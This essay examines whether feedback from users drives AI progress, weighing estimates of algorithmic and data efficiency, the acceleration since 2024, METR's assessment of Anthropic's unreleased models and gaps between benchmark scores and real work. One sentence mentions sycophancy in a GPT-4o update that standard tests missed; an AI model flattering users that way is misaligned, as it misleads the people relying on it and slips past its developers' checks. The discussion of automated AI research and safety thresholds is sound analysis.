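Suppose a developer trains a new model with four times as much compute as last year's. On a set of tests, the new model does as well as last year's methods would have done with twelve times last year's compute. Researchers would say that effective compute has risen twelvefold. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 4, which leaves a residual of 12 / 4 = 3.

A better training algorithm might account for all of that factor of 3. Or a better network design might have contributed a factor of 1.5 and cleaner web text a factor of 2. Or the design might have contributed 1.5, cleaner text 1.25 and corrections from users 1.6. The residual is 3 in every case, so we can't tell from it how much came from users.

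The real figures are similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each year compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold and algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. Training datasets have also grown, by about 2.5 times a year, but the compute figure already includes this growth because training on more tokens takes more compute. Only the quality of the tokens affects the residual. If users' corrections teach the model more than the same amount of web text, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

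### Two estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that better algorithms act like a steady yearly increase in the number of weights and tokens. The best-fitting rates imply that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Growth in physical compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

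This estimate leaves out most of the ways users could have helped. It measures how well models predict text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank, and it excludes post-training. Most of the period it covers came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pretraining can therefore become much more efficient with little or no help from users, though we can't infer from this how much users have contributed since then.

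The halving time is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gave a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the lead author, calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

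Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method in work that Google DeepMind funded. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, an early form of the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of everything else. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within one family, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Across the three families they used, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

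The answer depends heavily on the family that supplies k.

| Family | Effect of compute (k) | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A smaller k means that compute helps less, so more of the same improvement has to come from something else and the residual is larger. The sixfold estimate is higher than the earlier figure and covers more of the period in which developers had millions of users. But the ranges overlap almost completely and the tests are different, so the higher estimate is not good evidence that users contributed.

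Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply similar halving times: 8 months (Ho and colleagues, 2024), 6 months (a guess by Dario Amodei) and 7½ months (from the falling price of using open models). These may describe different kinds of progress, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it easier to train.

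### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the residual from its parts in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced modern components with older ones to see how much more compute the models needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of only 7.9, while the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

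Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared LSTMs and transformers at larger scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Moving from the easy target to the harder one would therefore make algorithmic efficiency appear to rise 3.7-fold, although neither algorithm had changed.

They extrapolated this pattern to the compute that leading developers used in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and balancing model size and data as the Chinchilla law recommends reduces it by another factor of 3.7. All the improvements that help equally at every scale together add a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that on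 a logarithmic scale.

This leaves less of the residual for user feedback to explain, at least in pretraining up to 2023. Developers discovered that transformers beat LSTMs without feedback from chatbot users. The finding also shows that a growing residual is poor evidence that a developer is learning anything new, because an old invention yields larger gains as the developer's compute grows. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a sequence of ever larger transformers whose efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

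Their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Their total still falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. They name better data selection as one possible reason, but they ran no experiments on data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It also attributes most performance at the frontier, 80 to 90 per cent, to compute. The training compute of the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over this period, while methods that spread across the industry added a factor of about 7.5. Below the frontier, developers differ enormously in how much performance they get from the same compute.

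That difference allows a rough test of the feedback theory. If a company's advantage came mainly from learning from its users, the companies with the most users should be the most efficient. But Mertens and colleagues rank Microsoft highest, estimating that its models got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers' models did. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic data, so its advantage probably didn't come from users' conversations.

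However, the study measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Singh and colleagues found that Arena data brought no gain on MMLU. An exam of this kind would miss much of what developers learn from users.

### How much of the residual is better data?

Ho now thinks better data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. In the newsletter essay, his best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suggests that the rest came from better data and from algorithms that work best at large scale. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training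 compute, which better data would explain more easily.

He takes much of the argument from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares Qwen3 with the much older Llama 2, which has an almost identical design and training method but performs far worse. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. He likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

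Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, so part of the gain came from compute. He proposes a cleaner test that would train old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, later ran a small version of this test. They trained models from scratch using combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

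The combined saving is smaller than the product of these factors. Together the two changes saved about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over six years, whereas 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in network components, which saved 7.9-fold together when their separate effects implied 21.7-fold. When gains overlap like this, there may be no single correct way to divide the total among the causes.

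Patel and Han's result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering could leave it with too little training data. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

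If the result holds, it is evidence for the data hypothesis but gives little support to the deployment view. The 2019 dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset was built with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Both rely on human writing, and the first also relies on votes, but people voted on web pages, not on an AI system's answers. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could make many such improvements by testing different datasets in the laboratory, which would not require a product.

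### Where the better data came from

Developers have several ways to improve their data, and most don't require anyone to use an earlier model at work.

| Source of better data | Evidence that it helps | Does it need users? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering web text | 12-fold saving in compute in Patel and Han's small models | No |
| Answers from a larger model (distillation) | DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the compute | No, unless the larger model learned from users |
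| Paid experts and RL environments | Developers spend billions of dollars on data | No, though users' failures may suggest what to buy |
| Users' requests and votes | More than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style requests, with no gain on MMLU | Yes |

The DistilBERT figure, which comes from Ho's essay, exaggerates the saving because it includes the compute used to train the small model but not the large one it learned from. Ho isn't sure that distillation and synthetic data explain enough of the gains, because some studies that try to exclude both still find very fast progress.

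None of these studies measures how much of the gain from better data came from users. Millidge and Ho discuss data in general, and Patel and Han tested only public web text. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 doesn't give users' share either. Users might therefore have supplied a large part of the improvement in post-training data, or hardly any of it.

What developers spend on each source of training data doesn't show how much that source contributed to past gains. Developers pay experts for demonstrations, but a user may pay the developer for the session that produces a correction, so ranking sources by cost would put user data near the bottom however much it helped. The two sources also overlap. If customers report that an agent keeps misreading invoices and the developer pays an accountant to write practice tasks, the payment is recorded as spending on experts, even though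 the developer learned from deployment which tasks to buy.

The mix of causes behind past gains may also be a poor guide to the future. Forethought argues that today's improvements mostly draw on skills people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once a model is better than the bankers, it can't learn much from their demonstrations, and the developer has to create better data some other way. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, by having models practise on automatically scored tasks and think for longer. If those methods worked poorly outside programming and maths, results from real use could become more valuable than they have been.

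### The acceleration since 2024

Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024, so we can ask what changed then. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. The exact date of the ECI break is less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper also found a break in April 2024, but its method detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

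The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The frontier as a whole shows no sign of a second acceleration, although Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. Epoch AI's page *Our latest work* says the index has since moved to a new statistical method, so later scores may not be comparable.

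Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking which best predicted later ones. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks, which allow a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, are different from those developers have concentrated on in RL. But Epoch AI could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

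Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress accelerated are concentrated in programming and maths. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can easily check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

People who expect progress without users attribute this to developers finding a way to turn compute into skill wherever they could score answers automatically, and spending heavily on it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the pace will ease in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute and can't keep growing so quickly. The ECI figures to September 2026 don't yet show a slowdown.

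The pattern is also consistent with the view that deployment limits how fast AI improves. Reed treats programming as the main exception to the shortage of useful records, so he would expect AI to improve faster at programming than at other work.

The timing is harder to explain if deployment feedback limits progress. By April 2024, ChatGPT had been public for about 17 months, but frontier progress had not sped up in that time, so having many new users was evidently not enough. Patel could reply that developers had plenty of feedback but no efficient way to learn from it. He would then have to show that reasoning models improved because their training made better use of feedback, and not just because it included more scored tasks.

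Maths is a better test than programming because it separates automatic checking from customer demand. Few customers need a model to solve the competition and research-level problems in Epoch AI's maths index, so their corrections are unlikely to have caused the rapid rise in scores. Everyday writing and personal advice are the opposite case, with millions of users and hardly any automatic checks. Rapid progress there would be harder to attribute to scored practice alone, but none of the four measures was designed to track it.

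## Has progress slowed when models were not released to the public?

Models became much better at maths even though few customers needed them to. Removing all of a developer's customers and seeing whether its progress slowed would be more informative. No AI company is likely to agree to that, but companies do use new models only internally for weeks or months, and some have far fewer users than others. If feedback from outside users is the scarcest input, progress should be slower in both situations.

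### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026 come closest to a test. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw test scores for several models that Anthropic had not released, although they weren't studying feedback from users. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

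METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal information. According to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, and historical data on how efficiently its algorithms used compute and data. METR also saw staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

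METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forum user dprkay replotted the graph and estimated the recent trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

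According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. If a lack of outside users had badly slowed Anthropic's research, we would expect these models to lower the estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the acceleration today, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae puts AI's share at about 80 per cent, a figure METR considers very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, that share amounts to 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI use Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. Everything else that changed, including any increase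 in feedback from customers, would together account for the remaining 0.2.

METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR asked whether a shortage would prevent progress, not whether more data would speed it up. The published findings also group all data together, so they don't show whether METR considered customers' corrections separately from, for example, practice tasks. And Anthropic has many customers, so even if it has enough data, a developer with none might not.

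### Reasons to doubt the numbers

METR says it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Its team had some internal disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it isn't confident in its current view of them.

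*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, lists ways the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, because further automation may speed up research, or because the AECI has sometimes understated how fast models' real effects were growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks have greatly overstated progress on real work, though it relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google.

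People also disagree about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace, but he says the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well, which would make the lasting acceleration smaller than 1.9 times. Either way, the case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

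Readers can't check most of the reasoning either. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said describing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is sensible, but the same details are the evidence this dispute most needs, because they would show whether customers' data mattered.

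McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. It would be useful but could not replace METR's. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

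That threshold, which is part of Anthropic's safety policy, has two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Feedback from users would presumably be one of the other inputs, so anyone who judges that Anthropic has met the second condition is also judging that feedback was not the main cause of the acceleration. Outsiders have to judge this without figures for feedback.

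### How much feedback did Anthropic lose?

Even if every number is right, the assessment is a weak test of the feedback theory, because Anthropic lost very little feedback.

Keeping Model 2 private after July could not have lowered its own score, because a model's score depends on what its developer had learned by the end of training. It could only have affected later models, which Anthropic might have improved by studying how customers used Model 2. Model 4 is the most likely to show an effect, since it finished training last. By then Model 2 had been private for less than four months, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to turn any lessons into training data.

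Older models also remained in public use, and more people were using them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to feedback, since a customer may pay a lot and share no data. Still, Anthropic probably received much more feedback during the acceleration than in the slower years before it. This is weak evidence that feedback drove the acceleration, because the company's compute, staff and use of AI were all growing too, but it shows that Anthropic was far from cut off from feedback.

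Anthropic did lose feedback on the newest models' own mistakes. Suppose Model 2 can almost prepare a company's annual accounts, but the public model can't, so no accountant asks it to. Model 2's mistakes would make excellent practice tasks, but customers can't report them because they don't have the model. Their complaints about the public model would be about simpler work, some of which Model 2 already does well.

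This loss might have slowed Anthropic a little, but a small slowdown would be hard to detect. The AECI rises by 29 points a year, or about 7 points in three months. If missing feedback had cut progress by a fifth over those months, the newest model would have scored about 1.5 points lower. According to dprkay, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each differ from a public model of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is at least as much as that slowdown would cause.

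A slowdown from missing feedback could also have been offset by something else, such as help from AI. If that help alone would have made research 2.5 times as fast, and missing feedback reduced that speed by a fifth, METR would have measured a doubling (2.5 × 0.8 = 2). To rule this out, we would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had released the same models immediately.

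Anthropic's own staff were using the new models heavily in the meantime. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that it used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged. In informal polls, employees with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. But the answers leave little doubt that staff used the models heavily, so Anthropic could find many of the models' faults in programming and research without any customers.

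Even if the acceleration is credited to AI, the 80 per cent figure could include gains that also depended on feedback from deployment. An agent might read a million customer complaints, group them by cause and build practice tasks from the most common ones. METR would reasonably count this as AI speeding up research, but the agent couldn't have done it without the complaints.

The AECI may also miss faults that customers would have found, just as OpenAI's standard tests missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. An internal Anthropic model with a similar fault might score as high on the AECI as one without it. Reed would expect this of an isolated laboratory, and he already makes an exception for coding. METR's finding is a much bigger problem for anyone who thinks that customer feedback limits progress even at programming and AI research.

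Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report rapid improvement, based on METR's own tests of public models. Anyone can use those models, so these results avoid the problem of secret scores. But the tests cover abilities relevant to AI research, where a developer's staff can most easily take the place of customers, and METR warns in the title that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

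### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, but restricted access to the model and did not offer it to the general public until June.

Mythos was a large advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts its gain over Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index into about 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. Starting from a horizon of about 12 hours, that gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks. Nobody measured the 87 hours directly, and the conversion assumes that the old relationship between the two measures still holds. In Anthropic's own tests, which are firmer evidence, Mythos Preview completed two out of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

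Anthropic's biggest leap, Mythos, may have depended on public use of its models, since Anthropic trained Mythos before restricting access to it and had customers for its earlier models throughout. Mythos also belongs to a new family of models larger than Opus, so the jump may partly reflect extra compute. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the acceleration as a whole, not the difference between one model and the next.

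The models that came after Mythos are probably the best evidence in the Anthropic record against a strong form of the feedback theory, at least for work that the AECI measures. Anthropic developed them partly in the months when the public couldn't use Mythos. If public feedback on the best available model were essential, they should have been disappointing, but in dprkay's fit, scores rose faster after the Mythos jump than before Mythos existed.

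However, the restriction coincided with a change in how Anthropic's staff worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even a fourfold gain. It estimates, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as if Anthropic's staff had worked 1.55 times as fast. A gain of that size would be enough to hide the effect of a moderate loss of feedback. If research sped up by a third as a result and missing feedback slowed it by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out (4/3 × 3/4 = 1).

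Some outside users can also report faults under a restricted release. Jin and colleagues found that a model learned more from many people than from a few, so the developer may learn less from these users than from the public, even if they use the model a lot. A few selected organisations would probably find many of the faults that affect their own kind of work, but hardly any of those that a teenager or a small shop would run into.

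### Developers with fewer users

Comparing developers is another way to look for the effect of feedback. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, generally learn less from each user because they don't receive the logs when people run the models on their own computers. Some, such as DeepSeek, also run their own chat services, so they still get some feedback. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed models, or about 5 ECI points at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

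If the feedback theory is right, a rival with fewer users should fall further behind the leader over time. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and the rival starts 5 points behind, or about four months at the leader's pace. If a shortage of users halves the rival's pace to 7 points a year, it will be 19 points behind after two years, or about 16 months. If the gap instead stays near four months, the rival is improving as fast as the leader despite having less feedback.

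That is weaker evidence against the feedback theory than it would be if each company developed its models independently. A rival can distil the leader's models, and distillation can pass on what the leader learned from its customers.

Suppose the leader's model keeps entering credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes, as ordinary invoices. Thousands of bookkeepers correct it, the leader trains on their corrections, and the next model gets credit notes right. A rival then buys access to that model, gives it 10,000 business documents and records how it enters each one. After training on these answers, the rival's model also handles credit notes correctly, although the rival has never had a bookkeeper as a customer and may not know that the mistake used to be common.

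The rival can benefit without deliberately copying. People publish a lot of AI-written text and code, and some of it ends up in the web data that other developers use for pretraining. Staff who change jobs may also bring what they learned from their old employer's users, such as which faults customers complained about most.

If copying takes four months, the rival will stay four months behind whether or not the leader's progress depends on feedback from users. Losing its own few users would then make little difference to the rival, but if the leader lost its users, both companies might slow down. A short lag therefore shows that a company can stay close to the frontier with little feedback of its own, but not that the frontier would advance as fast if no company had any.

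A rival that distils the leader's model sees its answers, but not the complaints behind them or the tests that the leader wrote afterwards. It also has to ask about the right things, so if none of its 10,000 documents is a credit note, its model may keep making the old mistake. A company with few users is more likely to leave such gaps because it has fewer ways to find out what customers need. If user feedback matters, then, rivals should trail by more on specialised office work than on popular benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up. Epoch AI's four-month figure can't show this difference because it is a single estimate of the overall gap.

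Restricting a model makes it harder to copy, so comparing rivals' progress before and after its release could help measure how much they depend on copying. Few outsiders could collect answers from Mythos before June, and none should have been able to collect them from Model 4 while it stayed inside Anthropic. If rivals keep up mainly through distillation (training on another model's answers), they should fall further behind such a model while it is private and catch up after its release. The release date should make little difference if they keep up through their own research. Rankings of public models would not show rivals falling behind, because those rankings don't include the private model until its release.

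A developer that appears to have no user feedback may still benefit from feedback given to another developer. Microsoft used OpenAI's models to produce some of the synthetic data for its small Phi models, so Phi could have picked up what those models had learned from OpenAI's users. To find a developer with no feedback, we would have to check both who uses its products and where its synthetic data came from.

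## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work?

Researchers can look for a shortage of feedback by comparing a model's benchmark scores with its performance at work, even if every developer has users. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, the goal may change halfway through a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the project went well. A developer can practise benchmark-like tasks without any users, but it learns what a workplace needs mostly from the people who work there. If feedback is the scarcest input, benchmark scores should rise faster than performance at work.

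This prediction is that the gap between benchmarks and work will widen. Suppose models can complete four-hour tasks on a benchmark but only 15-minute tasks at work, and both lengths double every four months. The benchmark tasks are 16 times as long, a difference of four doublings, so performance at work will stay 16 months behind. Customers may find that lag annoying, but nothing is slowing progress at work more than progress on the benchmark. If the length at work doubles only every eight months, the ratio between the two lengths grows from 16 to 128 in two years, and we would have to ask what is slowing progress at work.

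### Code that passes the tests

In programming, benchmark results can be compared with people's judgements of the same work. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on its solutions. In an actual project, the maintainers also read each solution and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

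The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore treats 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model scores 50 per cent if maintainers accept 34 per cent of its solutions.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

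METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons at 50 per cent success. The table lists the models from oldest to newest.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

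The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate didn't narrow with newer models, and it may have widened. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Counting only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink. METR calls the overall result weak evidence that the acceptance rate is rising more slowly. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

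The rejected code may not be a direct result of missing feedback from deployment, even though a project's conventions are the sort of thing a developer learns from its users. Each model had only one attempt and received no comments, whereas a new human contributor would normally get a list of corrections and try again. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the remaining problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

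GPT-5 passed the tests slightly more often than Claude Opus 4 on this measure, but its horizon was half as long when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 also came mostly from better code quality. Developers can evidently make progress on things the automatic tests don't measure. Anthropic may have learned how from its customers, from its own programmers or by paying for stricter graders.

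### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also look at how often their agents succeed at the work staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that reads the records of sessions in the company's research organisation and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

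OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the estimated rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress on real work, but the rates are still far below what benchmarks would suggest. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks in METR's latest tests that take a person about a working week.

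Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from such figures that benchmarks badly mislead people about AI research. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for broken tools. He then extrapolates the newest models' benchmark horizons from their ECI scores, assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

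Google published data for only one period, so nobody can tell from it whether the gap at Google is growing. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, Google concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. It says AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

Part of the gap comes from who did the tasks. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher one hour might therefore count as ten hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about 3 and 4.

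The length of METR's horizons is uncertain for other reasons too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Growth is therefore safer to compare than the size of the gap, and the feedback theory's prediction is also about growth.

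### How fast did OpenAI's real horizon grow?

The answer depends heavily on the success rate. We can make a rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures if we assume, as METR does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter group and 0.15 for the longer, so each doubling halved them. In October, they were 0.85 and 0.54, so each doubling cut them by only 37 per cent. Extrapolating these two trends gives the following horizons.

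| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

According to Faisal, METR's benchmark horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would be 3.8 times as long after seven months. METR usually quotes horizons at 50 per cent success, but Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that its horizons at 80 per cent have grown at a similar rate. OpenAI's real horizon therefore grew faster than the benchmark horizon at 25 per cent success, somewhat more slowly at 50 per cent, and hardly at all at 80 per cent.

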